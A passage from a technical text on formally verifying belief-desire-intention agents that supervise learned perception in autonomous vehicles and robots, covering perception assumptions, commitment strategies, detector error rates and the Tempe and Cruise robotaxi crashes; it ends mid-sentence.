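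These faults appear when events arrive in an order or combination the programmer did not expect. Testers try some of the possible sequences, whereas AJPF checks every sequence the test program can produce. It will not detect that the plans ignore fallen trees, because the engineer's list has no percept for a tree. It also cannot detect that a belief is false.

### From a decision guarantee to a stop at the crossing

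A proof about an agent's beliefs can support a conclusion about the world if it is combined with assumptions about how the two are related. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues show this with a simulated robot that searches a grid for an earthquake survivor. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot eventually believes it sees a human or eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the survivor, they assumed that it believes it sees a human exactly when it shares a square with one, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the survivor does not move. An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion for a grid of nine squares. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the survivor could keep moving out of the robot's way.

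The same reasoning applies to the crossing. Take the agent that overrides a learned controller, and suppose it is correct about being near the crossing. Let `person` stand for the fact that someone is ahead, and `person_ahead` for the agent's belief. The argument has three premises:

1. **Decision guarantee:** if the agent believes a person is ahead, it brakes. In symbols, □(B person_ahead → ◇A brake).
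2. **Perception assumption:** if a person is ahead, the agent believes it. In symbols, □(person → B person_ahead).
3. **Control assumption:** if the agent brakes, the vehicle stops in time.

Together, these premises imply that the vehicle stops in time if a person is ahead. This is a guarantee about the whole system, but AJPF can prove only the first premise.

AJPF can prove that the agent eventually brakes, but not that it brakes within half a second, so the third premise has to cover all the timing, including the agent's response time. A car braking hard from 50 km/h takes 12 metres to stop. If half a second passes between the percept and the braking, the car travels another 7 metres first. The control assumption is then false for anyone less than 19 metres away when the percept arrives.

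The decision guarantee still holds if the detector misses a pedestrian, because AJPF's test program contained no pedestrians and issued percepts without tying them to any facts. A missed pedestrian gives the agent the same input as an empty road, and AJPF has already checked that input.

| Road | Percept | Agent's choice | Decision guarantee | Perception assumption | System guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
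| person ahead | `person_ahead` | brakes | holds | holds | holds, if the brakes work in time |
| person ahead | none | leaves the controller in charge | holds | fails | fails |
| empty | `person_ahead` | brakes needlessly | holds | holds | holds |
| empty | none | leaves the controller in charge | holds | holds | holds |

In the second row, the vehicle may still stop if the controller chooses to brake, but nothing in the proof ensures that it will.

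The decision guarantee still holds after a perception error if the test program could have produced the same percepts in the same order. It does not cover a percept that AJPF never gave the agent, such as `cyclist_ahead` from an updated detector. It also does not cover a combination of percepts that the engineer excluded as impossible. Even if a driver never presses both pedals at once, a faulty sensor could report it.

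A false belief can even lead an agent into harm while the proof about the agent remains valid. Fernandes and colleagues verified a simulated taxi that, when it cannot avoid a collision, steers towards the obstacle that will damage it least. If a concrete post is wrongly labelled "low damage", the taxi will choose the post, as the proved property requires.

### Which perception error is harmful depends on the plan

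The perception assumption for the overriding agent runs from fact to belief: every person ahead must produce a belief. An agent that lets the controller accelerate only if the road is clear needs an assumption in the other direction. Suppose AJPF has proved that, near the crossing, this agent passes on a command to accelerate only if it believes `road_clear`. To conclude that it never lets the vehicle accelerate towards a person, one must add

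□(B road_clear → ¬person),

which means that whenever the agent believes the road is clear, nobody is there. The detector may now miss people safely, provided that it stays silent when it does, because the agent brakes when it receives no report. The harmful error is a false report that the road is clear.

Default negation removes this protection. If the programmer writes `not person_ahead` in place of `road_clear`, the agent proceeds whenever it lacks the belief that a person is ahead. The required assumption becomes

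□(¬B person_ahead → ¬person).

This is logically equivalent to □(person → B person_ahead), the assumption behind the overriding agent. A plan that appears to require a clear road therefore fails whenever perception misses a person, just like a plan that brakes only when it receives a report.

| Plan | What perception must get right | Harmful error | Error that causes a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
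| Brake if `person_ahead` | Report every person. | a missed person | a false report of a person |
| Proceed only if `road_clear` | Report a clear road only when it is clear. | a false report of a clear road | no report on an empty road |
| Proceed if `not person_ahead` | Report every person. | a missed person | a false report of a person |

Suppose 1,000 camera frames each contain a person, and the detector reports `person_ahead` in 970, nothing in 25, and `road_clear` in 5. The first and third plans would fail to brake in 30 frames, while the second would fail in 5.

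In the search robot built by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, default negation can turn a missed person into an explicit false belief. When the robot is in a square and does not believe that it sees a human there, it adds the belief that the square is empty. Once it believes that every square is empty, it concludes that the whole area is empty and leaves. AJPF proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found a human or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, the robot leaves that person behind and the property still holds. Fisher, Dennis and Webster discuss this case and argue that the system is not incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

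### The case for verifying decisions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this position partly on practical grounds. Nobody can model the world exactly, so a proof about real outcomes is only as reliable as the approximate model it uses. An agent's choices, by contrast, form a limited set that a computer can search completely.

The assumptions in a detailed model of the world also tend to be hidden in its code. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues prefer to state them as separate premises, such as their assumption that the survivor stays still. A reader who knows that survivors may crawl towards a sound can then see that the conclusion does not cover those who do.

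Their other argument compares the agent with a human operator who has the same information. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with suitable information and capabilities will try to keep the aircraft safe, and examines the pilot's choices no further. With a BDI agent, engineers can check those choices. They translated part of the British Rules of the Air into properties such as

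□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)),

which requires the agent to believe it is heading right whenever it believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on. They also consider it important to distinguish an agent that chooses an action it believes to be dangerous from one that causes harm because its beliefs are wrong. A successful proof rules out the first possibility for the dangers that its properties describe, so after an accident investigators can concentrate on perception and control.

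### The objection that safety is about outcomes

A proof that the agent brakes whenever it believes a person is ahead does not protect a pedestrian the agent fails to detect. The guarantee is also the same whether perception is good or bad. If the lens cap were left on the camera, the agent would never believe `person_ahead`, so the property would hold on every journey.

The comparison with a human operator has a similar weakness. A person given only the agent's percepts might make the same choice, but a human driver isn't limited to a fixed list of percepts and, when dazzled by the sun, can notice the problem, slow down and look again. A detector that misses people in low sun may be much worse than a human driver, even if the agent using its output makes flawless decisions.

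Fisher, Dennis and Webster present their method as covering only the agent's choices, and accept that the accuracy of its beliefs needs separate analysis. The proof is then one premise of a larger argument, as it was for the cruise-control agent. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car ahead. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`, and connected the two proofs by assuming that the software calculates `safe` correctly.

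When several proofs are combined, it is easy to overlook the assumption that an agent's beliefs are true. Dennis describes a vehicle convoy that was verified with two tools. AJPF proved that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes that the leader has confirmed its request. UPPAAL, which can check timing, proved that when a vehicle receives this confirmation, the vehicle behind the gap has increased its distance from the one in front. Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. That conclusion also requires that a vehicle believes it has received confirmation only when it has. The assumption is reasonable for a radio message that the software records directly, but it would be much less secure if a neural network had to judge from a camera image whether the gap was open.

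The reply therefore works only where evidence supports the perception assumption. For a distance sensor, the manufacturer's error bound may be enough. The assumption that a learned detector reports every person is almost certainly false, since such detectors make mistakes even on ordinary images. A probability can replace this assumption, but the conclusion then becomes a probability too.

### How engineers use the method now

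*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes behavioural properties from cognitive ones. An observer can assess behavioural properties from a system's inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties concern how the system reasons, so assessing them requires access to its internal processes or justified inferences about them. AJPF has that access because a BDI agent, unlike a learned controller, stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements.

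The most recent published application to a BDI filter is a nuclear inspection robot. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, placed a Gwendolen agent above the robot's navigation software. The architecture is meant to supervise controllers that may include neural networks, although this robot used conventional navigation and a LiDAR threshold. The agent has one plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
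```

The robot's software issues `too_close` when the LiDAR measures a distance of less than 5 centimetres. AJPF proved

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped).

This property guarantees less than it appears to. The plan adds the belief `stopped` after sending the stop command, so the agent holds that belief even if the brakes fail and the robot keeps rolling. Also, in the published extract, the test program supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the complete program does the same, the agent never believes it is too close during the check, so the property would hold even for an agent with no plans.

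Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that, after a stop request, a program between the agent and the motors replaces every movement command with zero speed. The proof covers a model of the program written in the verification language Dafny, but the robot runs a Python version. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time they moved obstacles into its way. They state that the AJPF proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors, and that stopping may not be safe if the robot halts beside a hazard.

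Papers that cite this result can leave out its limits. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making automated laboratories safe, presents Safe-ROS as a practical example of formal verification. One requirement it gives as an example is that a robot which detects an obstacle "must stop within the specified time bound". Benjumea and colleagues did not prove a time bound, because AJPF cannot express one, and their property concerns the agent's belief that the robot has stopped.

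Engineers can guard against this by placing each proof in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for every step. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) applies formal verification this way, though not to BDI agents. Its main example is a robot that must stop and drop a flag when it detects a dangerous gas. A proof that the software does so can support one step of the argument, but another step needs evidence that the sensor detects the gas.

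A theorem can also state the assumption explicitly. *GARV* (2026) checks high-level robot plans against rules such as never entering a particular area. It explores every route in the description of each step, and issues a certificate if none breaks the rule. The theorem applies only if these descriptions include every route that the robot's software can produce. If the robot sometimes cuts a corner through the forbidden area and the description omits that route, it can break the rule even though its plan was certified.

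## What commitment to an intention guarantees when a belief is false

Braking for a pedestrian takes a second or two, during which the agent receives dozens of new lists of percepts. One bad frame can make the agent release the brake if it reconsiders its intention at every list, but if it never reconsiders, it may brake to a halt for somebody who was never there. BDI researchers call the rule for keeping or dropping an intention a commitment strategy. Their theorems about when a committed agent succeeds, like the model-checking results, are mainly about what the agent believes.

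### Three commitment strategies

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies in a logic where several futures are possible at every moment. "Inevitable ψ" means that ψ holds in all of those futures, and "optional ψ" means that it holds in at least one. BEL, GOAL and INTEND mark what the agent believes, has as a goal and intends. p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. Let φ be "the vehicle has stopped short of the crossing".

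A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)].

If the agent intends the vehicle to stop short eventually, it keeps that intention, whatever happens, until it believes the vehicle has stopped short.

A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible:

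INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))].

An open-minded agent gives up when it believes it has succeeded or when φ is no longer one of its goals:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))].

Rao and Georgeff (1995) give a working example of single-mindedness. The agent that sequences landings at Sydney airport keeps its sequence until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it no longer believes that the next aircraft can meet its assigned time.

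In this logic an agent can intend only what it believes to be possible, so a blindly committed agent that keeps its intention must also keep believing that it can succeed. The 1995 article describes such an agent as denying any change to its beliefs that conflicts with its commitments. An agent blindly committed to braking, for example, could not accept evidence that the brakes had failed. ML-MAS has a short-lived version of this, since its orchestrator repeats a brake command for a set number of frames without consulting the agent.

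### When believed success is real success

To prove that a committed agent gets anywhere, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no intention lasts forever:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ).

The result for blind commitment then takes two steps. The intention must end at some point, and a blind agent ends it only by coming to believe φ. Therefore

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ).

A single-minded agent can also drop its intention if it stops believing that success is possible, so the theorem needs the further premise that the agent keeps believing this until it believes it has succeeded. For an open-minded agent, φ must remain a goal until then.

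All three results establish only that the agent will eventually believe φ. To conclude that φ itself will eventually hold, Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent's beliefs are true, BEL(φ) → φ, and call such an agent competent. The conclusion then becomes inevitable ◇φ, and the vehicle does stop short. Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents will often fail this condition because it also covers beliefs about the future. A weaker version, limited to beliefs about the present or about the agent's own basic actions, is enough.

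These proofs rely heavily on the axiom that intentions end. A programmer can write a rule for keeping an intention, but no rule can ensure that the intention will end in success. A blindly committed agent will keep trying to brake forever if the brakes have failed and it never comes to believe that it has stopped. This violates the axiom, so the theorem no longer applies to the agent. Rao and Georgeff point out that the theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and that an agent cannot enforce the extra premises for single-minded and open-minded commitment.

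They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe φ if it performs only intended actions and its beliefs about reaching φ survive each action. They consider this reasonable in a world free of surprises, but an unreliable sensor produces surprises even in such a world. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop, and its estimate of the distance to the crossing jumps from 15 metres to 8. The car loses its belief that it can stop before the crossing, although nothing on the road has changed.

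An agent whose beliefs are all true may still fail to stop at the crossing, because it may have no belief about the pedestrian. It forms an intention to stop only after the detector reports somebody, so commitment has no effect before then.

### Cohen and Levesque's account

A year earlier, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had also defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. They define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, rather than as a separate attitude, using what they call a persistent goal. As Creel (2005) states the definition in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will not give up this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true (□¬p).

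A single-minded agent gives up when it lacks the belief that success is possible, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent gives up only if it believes success is impossible. This difference matters when perception is poor. If fog leaves the agent unsure whether the crossing is 15 metres away or 8, the single-minded agent may give up on stopping before it, but Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps braking. Default and explicit negation differ in the same way in a plan context.

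Under their success theorem, p eventually becomes true if the agent has p as a persistent goal, is always right when it believes p, and never comes to believe that p is impossible before dropping the goal. The requirement of true belief is narrower than Rao and Georgeff's general axiom because it concerns only p.

Creel reports a counterexample by Munindar Singh, whose goal was for Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, to stand on top of Mount Everest. Singh could hold this goal, never come to believe it hopeless, and reliably recognise whether Kohl was on the summit. The theorem then implies that Kohl will get there, even though neither man has tried to make it happen. Cohen and Levesque also assume that no such goal lasts forever, so the proof again rules out the obvious outcome, in which the agent simply keeps the goal.

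*Combining Intentions and Know-How* makes the same objection to Cohen and Levesque's theorem, remarking that "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", and calls Rao and Georgeff's similar result equally unsatisfactory. Its own success theorem requires an agent to have a strategy, know how to carry it out and act accordingly. That is a better description of a car that stops. But the theorem again relies on the control assumption, because know-how requires actions that succeed, and a driver who knows the route to work will not get there if the car breaks down. It also relies on perception, since the agent has to know which action is safe to choose next.

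### How a false belief ends an intention or keeps it alive

An agent's commitment strategy determines which errors make it release the brake. Suppose the agent intends to stop before the crossing because it has detected a pedestrian, and it returns control to the learned controller if it drops that intention.

| Error while braking | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels lock on ice, the speed sensor reads zero, and the agent believes it has stopped. | lets go | lets go | lets go |
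| A bad distance reading removes the belief that it can stop short. | keeps braking | lets go | lets go |
| The detector loses the pedestrian, so stopping is no longer a goal. | keeps braking | keeps braking | lets go |

In the second row, the open-minded agent drops its intention because Rao and Georgeff let an agent have only goals it believes are possible. In the third row, the single-minded agent keeps its intention because that intention is to stop, and losing sight of the pedestrian does not make stopping impossible. If the programmer had written the intention as "wait until the pedestrian has gone", all three agents would treat a false report that the road was clear as success and drive on.

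An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping an intention it should have dropped. If the brakes fail and no sensor reports it, all three agents keep braking when they might have steered onto the verge. If the pedestrian has crossed but the detector mistakes a poster on a bus shelter for a person, even an open-minded agent stays where it is.

BDI languages implement these rules as tests on beliefs. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, give a pattern for Jason in which a goal counts as achieved only when the agent believes it. Applied to the crossing, it reads:

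```
+!stopped_short : stopped_short <- true.
+!stopped_short : near_crossing <- brake; ?stopped_short.
+stopped_short  : true <- .dropGoal(stopped_short, true).
```

The test `?stopped_short` makes the second plan fail if the agent still does not believe it has stopped when the plan reaches its end, so the plan does not count as successful merely because its last step has run. Another plan can then try again. The third plan drops the goal as soon as the agent believes it has stopped, so a single false `stopped_short` belief ends the braking.

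Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, build such tests into their own language. A programmer writes Goal(φs, P, φf), which means pursue φs by running program P and fail if φf becomes true. The agent monitors both conditions and drops the goal as soon as it believes either, so that it doesn't keep pursuing a goal it has already achieved or cannot achieve. Sardina and Padgham also criticise AgentSpeak for letting an agent drop a whole intention when its next step is blocked, since the obstruction may be temporary. The loss of a belief for one frame may be temporary too, but their agent tests both conditions against whatever it currently believes.

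In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an agent that dropped a goal because it believed the goal was impossible may adopt it again after learning that the belief was false. This helps if the correction comes in the next frame and there is still room to stop. It does not help an agent that never learns of its error, and checking the agent's attitudes against each other will not reveal the error. van Zee (2020) treats an agent as committed as long as its beliefs and intentions are coherent, but a false belief that the road is clear is coherent with an intention to drive on.

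### Twenty frames at the crossing

To estimate what persistence can achieve, suppose an agent has just started to brake for a pedestrian and its detector examines 20 more frames over the next second. The detector misses the pedestrian in 2% of frames, and the misses are independent.

If the agent decides afresh at every frame, it keeps the brake on throughout only if the detector succeeds 20 times in a row. The probability that it releases the brake at least once is therefore

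1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

In about 33% of approaches, the brake comes off at some point. Most of these approaches will not end in a collision, because a car that coasts for one frame at 50 km/h travels only 0.7 metres further before it stops. But when the brake comes off, the agent hands the car to a learned controller, which may accelerate rather than coast.

Now let the agent release the brake only after three misses in a row. Two plans are enough:

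```
+!frame(F) : person_ahead & near_crossing
           <- -+misses(0); brake.
+!frame(F) : near_crossing & misses(N) & N < 2
           <- -+misses(N+1); brake.
```

The operator `-+` replaces the old value of a belief with a new one. Each sighting resets the count to zero, the second plan keeps braking through two misses, and at the third no plan applies. A run of three misses can start at any of 18 frames, so the probability of a release is at most

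18 × 0.02³ = 0.000144,

or just under 0.015%. A model checker could prove that the agent holds the brake until the third miss. It could not prove the 0.015%, which depends on the misses being independent.

Suppose instead that the detector recognises 98% of people in every frame and the other 2% in none. It still misses 2% of frames on average, so a test that counts single frames would give it the same score. But the agent never forms an intention to brake for the people the detector misses, so it has no intention to persist with. The filter therefore fails in 2% of approaches, whether it waits for one miss, three or thirty before dropping an intention.

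Between these extremes, misses may come in short bursts. If the detector misses 2% of frames overall but has a 50% chance of missing again after each miss, the probability that a run of three begins at any given frame is about 0.0102 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00255. Over 18 possible starting frames, the chance of a release is at most 4.6%, roughly 300 times the figure for independent misses. Real detectors tend to repeat their errors because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

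### What persistence costs when the first report was false

Keeping an intention is harmful if the agent should never have formed it. Suppose the detector reports a person on an empty road in one frame and then corrects itself. An agent that decides afresh each frame brakes for that frame only. If the car brakes hard, at 8 m/s², and the brakes respond at once, it loses about 1.4 km/h. Under the three-miss rule, the agent brakes for three frames and the car loses 4.3 km/h. A single-minded agent that intends to stop brakes until the car stops.

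| Rule after the first report | Brake released within 20 frames, independent misses | Approaches that fail if 2% of people are always missed | Cost of one false report at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| decide afresh every frame | 33% | 2% | 1.4 km/h |
| release after three misses in a row | at most 0.015% | 2% | 4.3 km/h |
| brake until stopped | 0% | 2% | a full stop |

If the detector wrongly reports a person in 1 frame in 1,000, independently each time, about 2% of 20-frame approaches to an empty crossing will contain at least one false report. Under the last rule, each of those approaches ends in an emergency stop, which is dangerous if a lorry is following closely. The three-miss rule avoids most of this braking and gives up almost nothing when misses are independent.

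A false first report does the most harm when only a further sighting can end the intention it triggers. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the agent must see that pedestrian reach the pavement before it moves off, the agent will wait indefinitely. A programmer can add a time limit, but then the agent will also release the brake when a real person has fallen on the crossing and the detector no longer recognises them.

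### How often an agent should reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested the value of persistence in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is the share of available points it scores. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent carried out before it planned again. The boldest agent completed its whole plan before reconsidering, while the most cautious reconsidered after every step.

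Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and planning was slow, because cautious agents lost time reconsidering plans that did not need to change. In a fast-changing world, cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could turn to a new one. Faster planning also favoured caution. Kinny and Georgeff then tried agents that kept to their plans but reconsidered after particular events, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than those that always carried on to the end of the plan.

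In all of these trials, the agent instantly had complete and correct information about the grid, so whenever it perceived that a hole had vanished, it was right. Rao and Georgeff, who cite the experiments in 1995, similarly assume that the agent can detect significant changes instantly. Under that assumption, the only drawback of looking again is the time it takes.

At the crossing, checking three short plans takes almost no time, so Kinny and Georgeff's main argument for boldness hardly applies. But each reading from an unreliable detector is another chance to receive a false percept, which is how a 2% error per frame became a 33% chance of releasing the brake. Their agents benefited most from noticing that a target had disappeared, but here a missed frame looks the same as a disappearance. An agent that relies on a learned detector therefore has reason to brake on the first report of a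 person but require more evidence before accepting that the person has gone.

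## How learned perception produces false beliefs

Waiting for several misses before releasing the brake helps only if the detector initially reported the pedestrian and its later mistakes are brief. A neural network guarantees neither, because it fails differently from a hand-written rule.

### Errors that no rule describes

Suppose a programmer means to issue `obstacle_ahead` when an object is closer than 20 metres but types 2 instead. The mistake is serious, but because it is symbolic, anyone reading the code can see it, work out which situations it affects (objects between 2 and 20 metres away) and correct it.

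A neural detector's mistakes cannot be traced to a line of code in this way. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. The detector's cut-off divides all such images into those for which the software issues `person_ahead` and those for which it does not. Training determines this boundary, which can separate two photographs that look identical to a human. Testers may notice that the detector often misses people in dark coats at dusk, but this describes some of the errors without giving the rule that produces them. The programmer of the crossing agent also cannot write a plan context that excludes these cases, because the agent has no beliefs about dusk or coats.

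*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the reasons why vision networks are hard to verify their size, their sensitivity to slight changes in the surroundings, and the lack of a formal specification. Engineers can't realistically define a lane marking by the colour of pixels, but they can specify the result they want, such as an estimated distance to the centre of the lane that is close to the true distance. Similarly, they can easily write down the requirement "report every person", but they have no definition of a person in pixels to check the network against.

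The agent always receives a well-formed percept from the network, so `~person_ahead` looks the same whether the road is empty or the detector has missed a child. Belief revision catches only contradictions, and a false `~person_ahead` is consistent with everything else the agent believes about an ordinary street. Revision can even remove a true belief. If the agent still holds `person_ahead` from the previous frame when a false `~person_ahead` arrives, an algorithm that gives priority to newer information will keep the false one.

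A more demanding check is to predict the next percepts and compare them with what arrives. *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception* (Rushby, 2022) recommends this for autonomous vehicles and explains how it can fail. If the perception system cannot detect red cars, the vehicle's model of the road contains none and predicts none, so there is no prediction error until the vehicle hits one. An error may appear earlier if a car that the system can detect moves behind the red one and unexpectedly vanishes. A false belief passes this check too as long as later percepts are consistent with it.

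### Missed objects and wrong labels

A missed pedestrian leaves the learned controller in charge, and the controller may still brake. A wrong label can be worse, because it can trigger a plan. Suppose the agent also has a plan for traffic cones:

```
+cone_ahead : left_lane_clear <- steer_around.
```

If the detector labels a crouching road worker as a cone, the agent steers past at a distance suited to a cone, even if the controller was about to stop. In that case, the filter replaces a safe action with a dangerous one. Some other wrong labels are harmless, such as confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist when the agent brakes for both. A detector's overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it is a poor guide to how often the agent will choose the wrong plan.

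### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software in this vehicle and in the San Francisco robotaxi discussed below turned sensor data into categories and chose actions based on them, though neither vehicle is known to have used a BDI agent.

The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that the vehicle detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

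| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
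| 1.2 | bicycle | in the test vehicle's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path.

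At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was about 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. The vehicle needed roughly 42 metres to stop under the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 23 metres remained.

The crash had other causes besides the changing labels, though the system reported no sensor failure. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to withhold braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because they were worried about false alarms. After that second, it would not brake hard if a collision was already unavoidable. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone until about a second before the crash.

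A BDI agent could lose information in the same way. Suppose it stores an object's label and history together, as in `bicycle(obj7)[frames(12)]`, where the annotation records that the object has been in view for 12 frames. When the label changes, Jason deletes that belief and adds `other(obj7)`, which has no history. A programmer can prevent this by storing the label and the history as separate beliefs, with the history tied to the object's identifier. Uber made a similar change after the crash so that its software kept the tracking history when a label changed.

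A plan for anything moving towards the vehicle's lane could have worked if the software had kept the object's previous positions. Requiring several identical labels in a row would not have solved the problem, because the count would have restarted each time the label changed. A plan triggered by `person_ahead` would not have helped either, because that percept never arrived.

### Unfamiliar scenes, missing words and misplaced confidence

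A classifier can give a definite answer even when the scene resembles nothing in its training data. Many classifiers compute a raw score zᵢ for each possible label and convert the scores into proportions:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The probabilities from a softmax classifier always add up to 1. Suppose a network trained only on bicycles, vehicles and pedestrians receives an image of a loose horse, and the raw scores for those labels are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax then gives "bicycle" a probability of 94%. This figure compares "bicycle" with the other two labels, and does not measure whether the horse looks like any of them. The agent then believes `bicycle_ahead` and overtakes the horse as closely as it would a cyclist. Some monitors try to detect unfamiliar inputs before they reach the agent.

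The agent's vocabulary may also lack a term for an object, as with the fallen tree at the crossing. Even a perfect detector then either reports nothing or uses the nearest available label. In Tempe the vocabulary included pedestrians, but the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Adding an "unknown object" percept helps only if the plans handle it sensibly, and the Tempe software treated its equivalent, "other", as stationary.

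Misplaced confidence in a detector's scores undermines plans written to be cautious. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of images with a score of 0.05 contain a person. Suppose the perception layer issues `~person_ahead` whenever the score is below 0.1, and 1,000 such frames have an average score of 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, about 50 of those frames contain a person. In low sun, the true number might be 200 even though the scores look the same. The agent would then receive four times as many false reports of a clear road as the programmer had allowed for. Good calibration on a large, mixed test set does not rule this out, because overconfidence in low sun can cancel out underconfidence elsewhere.

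### Why one wrong percept can change the whole plan

If a lane-keeping controller steers in proportion to the car's distance from the centre of the lane, a 10-centimetre error in that distance makes the steering angle only slightly wrong. But a plan context is either true or false, so a small error can change which plan the agent selects. If a detector's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the agent can switch from braking to letting the controller accelerate. Jason also checks the context only before the new plan's first step, and the plan may have many steps.

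A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much can depend on one category. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company submitted to the US road safety regulator, explains how the software chose what to do after a collision. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The choice depended on who else was involved, whether the impact was to the front or the side, and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. As BDI plans, a much simplified version of that choice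 would be:

```
+collision(side)  : true <- pull_over.
+collision(front) : true <- stay_stopped.
```

Both plans are reasonable for the situations their author had in mind, but a proof that the agent follows them would still hold even if the car dragged someone along the road.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the company's published investigation to trace how the software misread the collision. The software stopped tracking the pedestrian continuously 2 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It then recognised her only intermittently, last classifying her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. Its diagnosis of the collision relied on tracking data from just before impact, when the car's own body largely hid her from the LiDAR. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked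 them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move, and the car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for remote staff to step in.

Two simpler signals worked better than the classification. The robotaxi had begun to brake before it hit the woman because its sensors detected occupied space ahead, even though its software was no longer reliably identifying a pedestrian. Later, her trapped body made a wheel spin, and the car stopped because it detected the slip. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Plans that respond to an unidentified obstacle or to unexpected vehicle motion can therefore still work when a more specific label is missing or wrong.

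Testing is unlikely to reveal such a rare error. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company updated the software and said the updated version would have kept the car where it was.

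### Reasoning shortcuts

The errors described so far concern particular objects or scenes. A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still pass every test of the vehicle's decisions. This error, called a reasoning shortcut, arises when developers train the network through symbolic rules instead of correctly labelled examples of each concept.

There is a practical reason to train this way. Recordings of human drivers show when they stopped, whereas marking every pedestrian in every frame is expensive. Developers can therefore let a network produce two concepts, `person` and `red_light`, apply the rule

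stop ↔ (person ∨ red_light),

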